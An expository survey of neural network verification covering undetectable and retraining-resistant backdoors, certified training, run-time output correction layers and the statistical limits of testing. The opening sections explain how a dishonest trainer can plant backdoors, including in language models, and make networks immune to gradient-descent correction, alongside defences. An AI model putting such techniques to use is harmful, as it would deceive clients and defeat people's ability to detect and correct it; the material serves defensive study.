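Goldwasser and colleagues show that a dishonest trainer can also block the retraining step. The trainer can convert any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function but doesn't change under gradient descent. The new network stores its weights with enough redundancy that changing any single weight has no effect, just as the median of three copies of a number stays the same if we change one copy. The gradient of every loss function is therefore zero, so even if a verifier returned a genuine counterexample, gradient descent wouldn't change the network to correct it. Methods that change several weights together might still work.

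### Later results and possible remedies

Most networks in use have many layers, all trained by gradient descent. In 2024, researchers extended white-box undetectability to a wider class of networks, including language models. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), they had to use indistinguishability obfuscation, a much heavier cryptographic tool.

The 2026 paper studies a stronger property, statistical undetectability, which means that even someone with unlimited computing power cannot reliably tell backdoored networks from honest ones. Such a person could determine whether any network has counterexamples, so if the backdoored and honest networks are still indistinguishable, the honest ones must nearly always have counterexamples too. The dishonest trainer's advantage is knowing where the counterexamples are. If the honest networks were robust,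 this kind of backdoor would therefore be detectable.

It is still unknown whether a backdoor in an ordinarily trained network can be undetectable to someone with full white-box access. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes backdoors in modern image classifiers that defences based on inspecting the weights failed to remove or detect in experiments. It does not prove that the backdoors are undetectable with full white-box access, and such a proof would probably require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed.

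A client can reduce the risk by making the company prove that it ran the agreed training algorithm. Because the second method tampers only with random numbers, the client would also have to supply those numbers or check where they came from. This works when the company provides only computing power, but is much harder when the client also relies on the company's expertise.

A client can also remove some backdoors without finding them, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show. The idea is to work out the answer for one input from the classifier's answers to other, random inputs. If the correct answer f(x) is a linear function with no constant term, for example, then

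f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r. The client picks r at random and runs the classifier on x + r and r, but never on x itself. A carefully prepared x then no longer triggers the backdoor, because the random shift destroys the pattern. The client doesn't need access to the weights, but has to know in advance that the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. For many tasks, including most image classification, nobody knows of such a structure.

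## Building the proof into training

Baader and colleagues proved that there are accurate networks that interval arithmetic can prove safe, but they gave no method for training one. Certified training searches for such networks by gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm computes a bound on the worst output over a region of inputs, then adjusts the parameters to improve that bound. If the bound becomes good enough, it is a certificate, so the developer doesn't need to run a verifier after training.

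Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) gave an early argument for this approach in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*. They pointed out that a verifier is of limited use when a network breaks its specification, because its result doesn't show how to change the network. A bound can guide those changes because we can calculate how a small change in each weight affects it.

### Turning a region into a loss

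Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *ART*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A car's radar measures an object's speed v, which is positive when the object is approaching, and its angle θ. A network decides whether to report the object or ignore it:

- q₁ = ReLU(v + 0.5θ) and q₂ = ReLU(v − θ)
- report = q₁ − q₂ and ignore = 0.5q₁ + q₂

The rule is that "report" must score higher than "ignore" whenever v is between 0 and 5 and θ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which means the car must not ignore a stationary or approaching object in front of it. At v = 4 and θ = 1, "report" scores 1.5 and "ignore" scores 5.25, so the network breaks the rule.

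Over the whole region, interval arithmetic puts q₁ between 0.25 and 6.25 and q₂ between 0 and 4.5. "Report" therefore scores at least 0.25 − 4.5 = −4.25, and "ignore" at most 3.125 + 4.5 = 7.625. So "ignore" can beat "report" by at most 11.875. Certified training uses this number as a loss. (Lin and colleagues divide it by √2 to turn it into a distance.)

In the "ignore" score, the weight 0.5 multiplies q₁, which can be as large as 6.25, so lowering that weight by 0.01 lowers the bound by 0.0625. One gradient step on the four output weights, with a step size of 0.01, reduces the bound from 11.875 to about 11.08. A real run also adjusts the other weights and adds the ordinary loss on the training examples to keep the network accurate.

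The largest real gap is 6.375, at v = 5 and θ = 0.5, so almost half of the bound comes from the looseness of interval arithmetic. Splitting the region tightens the bound. If we halve both ranges, the bounds on the four pieces run from 3.125 to 9.125. Lin and colleagues alternate gradient steps with further splits, and in their example the loss reached zero after 11 rounds, with the region split into 76 pieces.

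### Why a loss of zero is a proof

The computed range for a piece contains every output the network can produce on that piece, and the loss is the largest violation anywhere in that range. If the loss is zero, no input in the piece can produce an output that breaks the rule. The pieces together cover the whole region, so a loss of zero on all of them proves that the network meets the specification.

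Penalty training has no such property, because it checks only sampled inputs. The loss used in the proof is zero even when the two scores tie, so a rule that requires one score to be strictly higher needs a small extra margin. Rounding errors can also affect the proof's calculation, as they do in verifiers.

Training can use any valid bound, however the algorithm obtains it. Dvijotham and colleagues trained a second network to supply the numbers they used to calculate the bound. That network's mistakes can make the bound looser but not invalid, because the formula gives a true upper bound whatever numbers go into it.

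### ART on aircraft and collisions

Lin and colleagues tested their algorithm, ART, on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, using linear bounds instead of intervals. ART splits the pieces with the largest losses first, up to 200 at a time. To decide which input to cut, it multiplies the width of each input's range by the slope of the loss along that input.

They trained each network on 10,000 random points, labelled by the original network, and tested it on another 5,000, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the original network.

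| Networks | Splitting | Proved safe | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 originally unsafe | Yes | 100% | 96.10% |
| 36 originally unsafe | No | 94.44% | 94.45% |
| 9 originally safe | Yes | 100% | 96.25% |
| 9 originally safe | No | 88.89% | 94.29% |

ART with splitting made every network safe, taking an average of 69 seconds each, and accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points. Leino and colleagues, who compare ART with their own run-time method, report a drop of nearly 6 points, but the accuracies they quote, 94.4% and 94.3%, match the runs without splitting, which left some networks without a proof.

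The nine networks that were already safe lost almost as much accuracy as the others. For these nine, safety and accuracy can't have been in conflict, because the original networks had both. The small training set may explain part of the loss. Training may also have pushed the networks towards functions that are easier to bound.

Boetius and colleagues' repaired networks stayed closer to the originals, with a median agreement of 99.6%, but were certified only for property 2. ART enforced all the properties that applied to each network.

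Lin and colleagues also tried retraining eight of the networks on counterexamples from a verifier. This failed in most cases, which they took as a sign that it is hard to produce safe networks with counterexample-guided loops. The later success of Boetius and colleagues suggests that much of the difficulty came from how Lin and colleagues retrained the networks, although enforcing several properties at once is also harder than enforcing one.

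ART did not fully succeed on a second task, predicting whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The specification has 500 parts, each requiring local robustness around one input.

| Network | Parts satisfied | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 328 of 500 | 99.87% | Not reported |
| ART without splitting | 420 of 500 | 86.3% | 419 seconds |
| ART with splitting | 481 of 500 | 96.83% | 583 seconds |

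After 100 passes through the data, ART had settled in a local minimum with 19 regions unproved. The network may break the rule in those regions, or it may obey it while the bounds are too loose to prove so. A complete verifier could distinguish these cases.

### How non-termination returns

ART's algorithm repeats until the safety loss is zero and the accuracy loss is below a chosen limit. Leino and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the safety loss will reach zero, so in principle the algorithm can run forever, like the train-verify-train loop. Lin and colleagues stopped it after 100 passes.

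The model y = θ − x shows both what certified training fixes and what it doesn't. The rule was y ≥ 0 for every x between 0 and 1, the cost was |θ|, and an early-exit verifier could keep the loop running forever by returning unhelpful counterexamples. Certified training uses no counterexamples. The lowest output over the region is θ − 1, so for θ between 0 and 1 the total loss is

θ + β(1 − θ),

where β is the weight on safety. If β = 2, the total is 2 − θ, and gradient steps of 0.1 take θ from 0 to the safe value 1 in ten rounds. If β = 0.5, the total is 0.5 + 0.5θ, which is lowest at θ = 0. Training then settles at an unsafe value and stays there, so it converges without terminating.

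Raising β solves the problem here, but other obstacles can remain. The architecture may contain no network that is both safe and accurate enough. Gradient descent may get stuck, as it can during counterexample removal. And if the bounds are too loose, training can reach a safe network without producing a proof of its safety.

An unfinished run is still useful, because every piece with zero loss has a proof. A developer can pass the remaining pieces to a verifier.

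### Replacing the loop in control tasks

Certified training suits control problems, where a rule often covers a whole region of states but each state consists of only a few numbers. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, used it to prove that a moving system never enters an unsafe state. They trained a small network to compute a function B of the system's state that meets three conditions:

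- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative at every starting state.
- Wherever B equals zero, it is falling as the system moves.

The value of B then starts at or below zero along any trajectory and can never become positive. The loss adds up bounds on the violation of each condition, with a small margin where the condition is a strict inequality, so a loss of zero proves that all three hold. The third condition is the hardest because the states where B equals zero shift whenever the weights change. At every training step, the algorithm therefore splits the state space and discards the pieces where B provably isn't zero.

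Set-based training ended with a proof in every run on 13 test problems, with ten random starting networks for each problem. On an eight-dimensional problem, it took 1.0 seconds on average. FOSSIL, which uses a train-verify-train loop, took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in 80% of its runs. Set-based training was faster than FOSSIL on nine problems and slower on four. The largest difference in FOSSIL's favour was on a problem where FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds and set-based training took 19.

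The perfect score depends on having chosen a suitable network and splitting method for each problem. Kranzlmüller and colleagues also tested three network designs with each of four splitting methods on three of the problems. Of these 36 combinations, six succeeded in every run and ten never succeeded. So a developer may still need several attempts, and an unsuccessful run doesn't show whether more training would help.

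In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) trained controllers to bring a system to rest at a target state. They trained a second network to compute a quantity like energy, which has to fall at every step. Their algorithm covers the state space with boxes and, after each pass, halves every box it can't yet verify. It cuts each box along whichever dimension gives the lowest loss.

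A controller could satisfy this rule trivially if the guarantee covered almost no starting states, so Shi and colleagues added a loss term that rewards a larger guaranteed region. The table compares their results for the 2D quadrotor, a simplified drone, with those of an earlier counterexample-guided loop.

| What the controller can observe | Verification time, loop | Verification time, certified training | Growth in guaranteed region |
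|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 16 times |
| Sensor outputs only | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 164 times |

For the full-state drone, training began with about 46,000 boxes and ended with 29 million. By then the algorithm had proved 95.6% of them. In the harder sensor-only version, it had proved 94.0%. Shi and colleagues then gave the boxes to α,β-CROWN, which finished the proofs. Without those boxes as a starting point, the sensor-only verification was still running after 12 hours.

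This method therefore shortens the loop without eliminating it. A separate verifier must still check the result, and if the check fails, Shi and colleagues suggest training further. The verification times also exclude training, which took 1.5 and 2.0 hours. Even the larger guaranteed region for the full-state drone fills only about 1% of the volume they considered, though in six dimensions a box with 1% of the volume has sides about 46% as long as the original box's.

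### Certified accuracy on images

For image classifiers, researchers usually measure certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change to the pixels alters the answer. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) retrained the main methods under equal conditions and tuned each one carefully. The table gives its best certified result in each setting, with pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

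| Images | Permitted change per pixel | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, certified training | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.5% | 98.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 91.3% | 78.8% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.3% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 48.0% | 36.0% | 27.7% |

Certified training barely lowers accuracy on handwritten digits, but it lowers it much more on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, even when the certification covers only changes too small for most people to notice.

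For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, ordinary accuracy falls by 12.5 points, and certified accuracy is another 14.4 points lower. Attacks succeeded on images that account for 11.1 points of this second gap. A stronger verifier could recover at most the other 3.3 points, for which Mao and colleagues had neither a proof nor a counterexample.

Adversarial training gives up much less accuracy. One such method reached 89.2% on CIFAR-10 and withstood attacks at 2/255 on 72.4% of images. The resulting network may well be more robust than the certified one, but the verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images it tried, with 1,000 seconds for each.

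Recent progress on these benchmarks has been slow. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.37 percentage points over the best earlier ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. SortNet, an architecture designed to limit how fast its outputs can change, still does better at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

Some earlier gains also came more from tuning than from new ideas. Mao and colleagues got 35.3% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with plain interval training, 0.1 points less than with their best method.

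They also found that different methods fail on the same images. For 93 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, none of six networks had a certificate at 0.1. If the networks had failed independently, there would have been almost no such images. Some images seem to be hard for all of these methods, so training several networks and picking the best one for each image would help only a little.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

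Most of the successful methods rely on intervals, even though these give the loosest bounds. Researchers attribute this to the way tight bounds can jump or bend sharply as the weights change. Gradient descent works badly when the slope at one point is a poor guide to what happens nearby.

Linear bounds can cause such jumps. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between −1 and u. A common rule uses z as the lower line if u is greater than 1, and 0 if u is less than 1. Raising u from 0.99 to 1.01 then drops the lower bound on the ReLU's output from 0 to −1, while the interval bound stays at 0. A tiny change in one weight can be enough to change u this much.

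The effect isn't universal. In Mao and colleagues' results, a method that adds linear bounds to interval training reached 22.1% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, compared with 19.8% for interval training alone. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, it reached only 32.6%, compared with 35.3% for interval training alone.

Interval bounds are loose, so a network has to restrict its weights severely to get a good one, which limits what it can learn. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) uses shapes that fit the possible outputs more closely. Its training method pulls every possible output towards the centre of the set, rather than following only the worst one. This shrinks the set, so a fast verifier can then complete the proof without splitting.

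The methods with the best certified accuracy avoid the problem in another way, by deliberately underestimating the worst case. One of them, SABR, attacks the image and computes interval bounds only for a small box around the worst input it finds. Another, MTL-IBP, uses a weighted average of two losses,

(1 − τ) · (loss under attack) + τ · (loss from interval bounds),

where τ is between 0 and 1. Neither method's loss is a true upper bound on the worst case. SABR's loss can be zero while a violation remains outside the small box. The MTL-IBP average could reach zero only if the interval loss did too, which would be a proof. But a low average above zero proves nothing, because it can lie below the true worst-case loss. The developer therefore has to run a verifier after training, as in the original loop.

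Training of this kind still makes verification easier. In a certified network, fewer ReLUs switch between active and inactive within the region around an image, so the verifier has fewer to split on.

### A region or a set of test points

Each ACAS Xu property covers a region that its designers specified in advance, so a certificate applies to every future input in that region. Image benchmarks have no such region because nobody can write a formula for every photograph of a cat, so researchers instead prove robustness in a small box around each test image.

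A certified accuracy of 64.4% is therefore an average over separate proofs. If new images come from the same source as the 10,000 test images, a verifier should be able to certify the same share of them, give or take a percentage point. But the figure doesn't guarantee anything about any particular new image. If the images come from another source, such as a different camera, even the average may not hold.

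A developer could run the verifier on each new image as it arrives, which could prove that small changes to the pixels would not alter the network's answer. The answer could still be wrong, and the verifier couldn't check this because a new image comes without a label.

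## Correcting unsafe outputs at run time

Certified training changes a network until it can be proved safe. A developer can instead leave the network unchanged and check each output before the rest of the system uses it. Leino and colleagues propose replacing the train-verify-train loop with a self-correcting layer added to the end of a trained classifier. The layer checks each set of scores against the specification and reorders them if they violate it.

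### How the self-correcting layer works

The layer handles rules about the order of the scores, such as "clear of conflict must not come last". It takes the input and the network's scores and works through these steps:

1. Check which preconditions hold for this input. If the scores already satisfy every rule that applies, output them unchanged.
2. Otherwise, combine the rules that apply into a list of alternatives. Each alternative is a set of comparisons, such as y₂ < y₀, that would satisfy all of those rules.
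3. Put the alternatives that let the network's top class stay on top at the front of the list.
4. Take the first alternative that doesn't contradict itself. To test for this, draw an arrow from the higher class to the lower one in each comparison. If the arrows form a loop, some class would have to score higher than itself.
5. Rank the classes in an order that follows the arrows, with the original top class first if possible.
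6. Give the highest of the original scores to the first class in the ranking, the second highest to the next, and so on.

If every alternative contradicts itself, the layer abstains, which means it gives no answer.

Leino and colleagues apply this to the scores [100, 900, 300, 140, 500]. These break property 2 because "clear of conflict", the first of the five classes, has the lowest score, and the property requires it to outscore at least one turn. Outscoring weak left would displace weak left from the top, so the layer puts that option last. In their example, the layer puts "clear of conflict" above weak right and ranks the classes as weak left, strong right, "clear of conflict", weak right, strong left. The new scores are [300, 900, 140, 100, 500].

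Other rankings would also satisfy property 2, which constrains the order of the scores but not their size. For the same comparison, the sorting method in the paper's appendix gives [140, 900, 100, 300, 500]. The choice of correction can change what the aircraft does, because ACAS Xu averages scores over several possible positions. Suppose a second, equally likely position gives 850 to "clear of conflict", 150 to weak left and the original scores to the rest. With the first correction, "clear of conflict" averages 575 and weak left 525, so the system advises no turn. With the second, "clear of conflict" averages 495 and weak left is still at 525, so the system advises weak left.

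### Why the guarantees hold for any parameters

Leino and colleagues prove two main guarantees:

- **Safety:** if any order of the classes satisfies all the rules that apply to an input, the corrected output satisfies them. The layer abstains only when no order does.
- **Transparency:** if any permitted order has the network's original top class in first place, the corrected output keeps that class on top.

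Safety holds because the classes can always be ranked in an order that respects the arrows if the arrows form no loop. We can pick a class that no arrow points to, rank it first, remove it and repeat with the remaining classes. Transparency holds because a class can come first exactly when no arrow points to it, and the layer first tries the alternatives in which no arrow points to the top class.

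So if the rules permit the correct class at every input, the corrected classifier is right wherever the original was. If a rule forbids the correct class, the layer still enforces the rule. The proofs also assume that no two scores are equal, because rearranging equal scores changes nothing. A program therefore has to break ties first.

Neither argument depends on the network's weights, so the guarantees hold for any parameters, even random ones. They also still hold after retraining, which would void an ordinary certificate. The network and the layer together are therefore certified, even if the network alone breaks the rule. For rules about class order, a developer can deploy a certified classifier even if the train-verify-train loop never ends.

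### Results and running time

With the layer, all 45 ACAS Xu networks satisfy every class-order property that applies to them. The collision-detection classifier satisfies all 500 of its local robustness rules, including the 19 that ART left unproved. On CIFAR-100, the layer removes every violation of the rule about related classes. Test accuracy stayed the same in every case. The proof already guarantees safety, so the experiments were needed only to measure accuracy and speed.

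| Classifier | Time added per input | Increase in prediction time |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.26 ms | Under 8-fold |
| Collision detection | About 0.5 ms | Under 3-fold |
| CIFAR-100, small network | 0.77 ms | About 12-fold |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.82 ms | About 6-fold |

The added time barely depends on network size. The layer took only 0.05 ms longer with ResNet-50 than with the small CIFAR-100 network, though ResNet-50 has about 24 times as many parameters. The number of classes matters more. In the worst case the number of alternatives also matters, since ten rules with four alternatives each give about a million combinations. In tests with random rules, adding rules or alternatives had little effect, because the layer can stop at the first combination that works. Leino and colleagues measured these times on a desktop graphics card rather than on avionics hardware, though ranking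 five scores is little work for any processor.

For ACAS Xu, as in the tests of ART, accuracy means agreement with the original networks, so the corrected networks' score of 100% doesn't show that their advisories were right. Some good corrections would even count as errors. Where a network breaks property 8, the layer has to change its advisory, which would lower measured accuracy even though the original advisory contradicted the table the network was trained to reproduce.

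### A correction is only as good as the rule

Property 3 forbids "clear of conflict" from having the highest score when an intruder is straight ahead. If it does, the layer must give one of the turns the highest score instead. The appendix's sorting method always picks the turn that the network scored highest. For example, if "clear of conflict" scores 5 and the turns score 3 (weak left), 2 (weak right), 4.5 (strong left) and 1 (strong right), the corrected output advises strong left. That may be the wrong way to turn, and Property 3 doesn't specify which turn is right. The network's preference for strong left is also somewhat suspect, because the network has just given a forbidden answer at the same input.

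A rule can also be too strict. Katz and colleagues reported that the violations of property 2 were acceptable behaviour, so the layer would rewrite acceptable scores and might change the system's advice. And a rule has no effect outside its precondition. Property 3 covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, so at 1,801 feet the layer would not correct an output of "clear of conflict".

The layer must also be able to check the precondition on each input. For ACAS Xu, this takes a few numerical comparisons. No program can reliably check a precondition such as "there is a pedestrian in the picture", and a program that could might make the classifier unnecessary.

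The 500 collision-detection rules avoid this difficulty because each one takes the network's answer at a known input and requires the same answer throughout the area around it. The layer in effect stores 500 answers. If the network's answer at a known input is wrong, the layer enforces that wrong answer throughout the surrounding area. It does not change the network's answers outside these areas.

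The layer can't enforce rules about the size of a score, which excludes one of the ten ACAS Xu properties. It also abstains when rules contradict each other. Leino and colleagues write that aborting the computation is unacceptable in a real-time system like ACAS Xu, so a developer has to make sure beforehand that the rules never conflict. This check doesn't involve the network, and the ACAS Xu rules pass it.

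### Certifying or refusing each prediction

A system can check robustness at a new input by attacking its own classifier, a method Marro and Lombardi call Counter-Attack. For each new input, an exact attack finds the nearest input with a different predicted class. If this nearest input lies within a chosen distance ε, the system flags the original and either rejects it or passes it to a person or a slower, more robust model.

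Suppose a classifier predicts class 1 when x is at least 0.5 and class 0 otherwise, and ε is 0.1. The system flags inputs between 0.4 and 0.6. An attacker who moves an input from 0.55 to 0.45 changes the class but triggers a flag. This always happens for changes up to ε, because if the altered input is within ε of the original, the original is also within ε of the altered input. The system's own attack will therefore find a different class nearby. (The theorem as printed covers changes "greater than or equal to" ε, but the argument works only for changes up to ε.)

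An attacker who can make larger changes must find an input that has a different class and is far enough from any boundary to avoid a flag. Marro and Lombardi prove that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, while running the defence is only NP-hard. Counter-Attack thus reverses the defender's usual disadvantage, at least in the worst case. Marro and Lombardi expect the attack to be easy in practice if the attacker can make changes much larger than ε. In the example, moving 0.55 to 0.39 is enough to change the class and avoid a flag.

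The exact attack takes a lot of computation. Marro and Lombardi ran exact and faster attacks on about 2,300 images from each of two datasets, using nine small networks per dataset. The experiments took about 45,000 core-hours, or roughly one per image and network. They searched for the nearest counterexample, and checking a single fixed distance should be quicker. Their combination of fast attacks overestimated the distance to the decision boundary by only 2–4% on average. If a fast attack finds a different class within ε, the flag is justified, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

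Refusals can also make the system useless. Casadio and colleagues tested accurate image classifiers with ordinary training and could prove local robustness on at most 1.5% of images, so a system that answered only when it had a proof would refuse at least 98.5% of them. Marro and Lombardi therefore see their method as a complement to robust training.

A much faster check uses a proven limit on how fast the scores can change. If the top class leads by 2 and its lead can shrink by at most 10 per unit of change in the input, the answer is safe for any change smaller than 0.2. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) builds such a limit into the network and adds an extra output class that signals a robustness violation. Training discourages this output, but the network must still refuse some inputs, because there has to be a gap between any two regions where it gives different answers. *A Formally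 Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a program that computes the limits once and then checks each output against them. The software verification tool Dafny checked the code for both stages. If the limit is loose, the check also refuses some answers that are safe.

### Layers that enforce limits on the output

Other layers change the scores themselves instead of reordering them. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, add a layer that enforces linear limits on the outputs, which can differ from input to input. For a single limit a·y ≤ b, the layer replaces the output y with

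y − a · ReLU(a·y − b) / ‖a‖².

One of their examples requires the first output to be at least x times the second. At x = 1, the output [3, 5] misses this requirement by 2, and the layer changes it to [4, 4]. This would be a tie in a classifier, so the developer should require a margin. With a margin of 0.2, the result is [4.1, 3.9].

HardNet's guarantee also holds for any parameters, so the developer can train the network with the layer in place and let it learn to work within the limits. Leino and colleagues tried such training with their own layer and saw no clear benefit. Min and Azizan tested the idea on a controller that steers a vehicle around two obstacles, measuring its performance by a cost, where lower is better.

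| Controller | Cost | Safety violations | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without limits | 422 | Yes | 0.23 ms |
| HardNet | 519 | None | 2.71 ms |
| Fixed controller, corrected at each step | 948 | None | 579 ms |

The formula works with several limits only if some output satisfies them all and the limits are linearly independent. Otherwise, as Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *CAffNet*, it can give an output outside the permitted region. Suppose an output y must satisfy y ≤ 1 and 2y ≤ 1. If the network outputs 1, the formula lowers it to 0.6, but the second limit allows at most 0.5. CAffNet avoids this by computing a correction for each relevant subset of the limits and choosing among the corrections that satisfy every limit. With ten limits, there are up to 1,023 such subsets.

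HardNet and CAffNet can't directly enforce a rule that contains "or", such as property 3, under which any of four turns may outscore "clear of conflict". *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025) introduces a layer for such rules. The layer processes the rules once before training, then corrects the outputs one at a time by moving each to the nearest permitted value (*Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, 2026). *DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) corrects all the outputs together, which can give a smaller total change. On a cooling-control task, the version with a full guarantee took about 29 ms per input, while the network alone took less than a thousandth of a millisecond. The number of combinations it considers can grow exponentially with the number of rules.

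Pal and Li also tested a classifier that identifies types of blood cell from gene activity. Their rules required that when certain marker genes were active, at least one of the matching cell types received a high probability. The layer enforced these rules whenever they were compatible. When they contradicted each other, it passed on the network's output unchanged, whereas Leino and colleagues' layer would have abstained. A user could therefore receive an output that breaks a rule without any warning. Random choices that followed the rules classified the cells poorly. The layer improved accuracy when there was little training data, but with more data the unconstrained network was more accurate.

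*HardNet++* (2026) extends output correction to nonlinear limits. The correction can be very simple when the network chooses from a fixed list. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026), a network chooses among 8,640 plans, and HardNet reduces to setting the probability of every disallowed plan to zero. The designers had to build a separate part to determine which plans to disallow, because the HardNet layer does not do this.

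### Shields for controllers

In control systems, a shield checks whether the controller's next action would take the system towards an unsafe state and, if so, substitutes a safe one. This requires a model of how the system and its surroundings respond to each action. The self-correcting layer needs no such model because its rules concern only the current input and output.

This difference matters for collision avoidance, where safety depends on a whole sequence of advisories. The ACAS Xu properties can depend on both aircraft's current speeds and headings but don't cover later steps. A shield could check those steps too, but its guarantee would depend on how well the model predicted the intruder's movements. Shields can also reduce performance. Min and Azizan note that shields usually override the controller with a backup policy and that developers typically can't include them in training.

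In *ShardNet*, Chung and Kousik (2026) build the correction into the network's last layer. The layer adjusts each action so that the next state stays in a control-invariant set, a set of states in which some action will always keep the system inside the set. They tested this on a simple system, an object that moves along a line under a controlled force, running ten steps from each of 3,000 starting points. Every run was safe when they had verified the set. With an unverified learned set, 0.67% of runs broke the safety limits, and 0.17% reached a state where the layer could find no permitted action. A system in that state needs a backup policy.

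Verifying the set brings back the train-verify-train loop. Chung and Kousik represent the set with a second neural network, search for counterexamples and retrain the network on those they find. In their test, the loop produced a verified set after 113 iterations. But they warn that correcting one counterexample can create others, and they cannot guarantee the training will succeed.

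## What can be assured about a classifier deployed without a proof

Correcting outputs at run time works only for rules that a program can check on each input. For other failures, the developer of an uncertified classifier has to rely on testing, safeguards in the surrounding system, and evidence that the team built the classifier carefully. Engineers worked out many of the limits of such evidence for ordinary software in the early 1990s.

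### What failure-free tests show

Suppose a classifier fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets. The chance of at least one failure in n independent tests is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

a formula that Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, apply to software in general. If n tests produce no failures, we can ask how large p could be before such a clean record becomes implausible. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n failure-free tests, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

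Leino and colleagues tested each ACAS Xu network on 5,000 random points and found no violation that called for a different advisory. By this formula, such violations affect at most 0.06% of inputs of that kind. ACAS Xu gives an advisory every second, so a rate of 0.06% in flight would still mean about two failures per hour.

Civil aircraft must meet a much stricter standard, most often quoted as less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They consider this reasonable because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Demonstrating this rate by testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years.

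Running many copies at once shortens the test, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli consider an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in ten billion hours. The table shows the expected wait for the first failure.

| Copies tested at once | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
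| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. They start with an observer who has no prior opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should put the probability of surviving another t hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A thousand clean hours therefore give an even chance of another thousand, and only about a one-in-a-million chance of a billion.

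Testing works well for more modest goals. Showing a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours requires 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 copies running at once can accumulate in about four months.

A small classifier can also run much faster than real time. A billion hours of ACAS Xu contain 3.6 trillion advisories, so a tester would need to run about 11 trillion independent inputs without a failure. At a million inputs per second, that takes about 125 days. Butler and Finelli were sceptical of accelerated testing because real-time programs usually use most of the available computing power and the tester also has to check every answer. But a network with 13,000 parameters needs little computing power, and a program can instantly check a rule like property 3.

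The test inputs would still have to match real flights extremely closely. Suppose the simulator leaves out a situation that occurs in one second out of every billion, and the classifier always fails there. The classifier could pass all 11 trillion tests and still fail 3.6 times per million hours, which is 3,600 times the permitted rate.

When people have to judge the answers, far fewer tests are possible. To show that an injury classifier misses fewer than one snippet in a million, a developer would need to test it on three million labelled snippets with no misses.

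### When the conditions or the network change

Test results apply only to the conditions of the test. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one setting from tests in another. Suppose a classifier makes no errors on 3,000 images taken in clear weather, which puts its failure rate below 0.1%. If it fails on 1% of foggy images and a fifth of the images in use are foggy, its real failure rate is at least 0.2%. The increase can be far larger, as it was for Sotoudeh and Thakur's digit classifier in fog.

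Retraining also weakens the evidence, because the old tests measured a different function. The developer can repeat them, but if they include the failures used in retraining, the network has been trained on some of its test cases. A perfect score then no longer supports the 3/n bound, and the developer needs new tests. A certificate for the old network doesn't cover the retrained one either, unless the developer has proved the rule for a range of parameters that includes the new ones.

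Software engineers have long used statistical models to predict how reliability grows as they fix faults. Littlewood and Strigini object that most of these models assume every fix works. A fix can introduce a new fault, and they say the possible harm from a bad fix is unbounded. They think engineers can gain confidence in a fix only by running the program for a long time afterwards without a failure. Retraining is riskier than most software fixes in this respect, because one update can change thousands of weights and affect inputs far from the counterexample.

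Even when every fix works, progress slows. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so the remaining ones are rarer and take longer to find. The table shows data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command and control system, with both times in the same units.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
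| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Test time grew almost twelvefold while the mean time to failure less than quadrupled. Butler and Finelli extend a similar trend to the reliability needed for aircraft. In one program, fixing six bugs reduced the probability of failure per input from 98% to 0.08%. If the trend continued, the team would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

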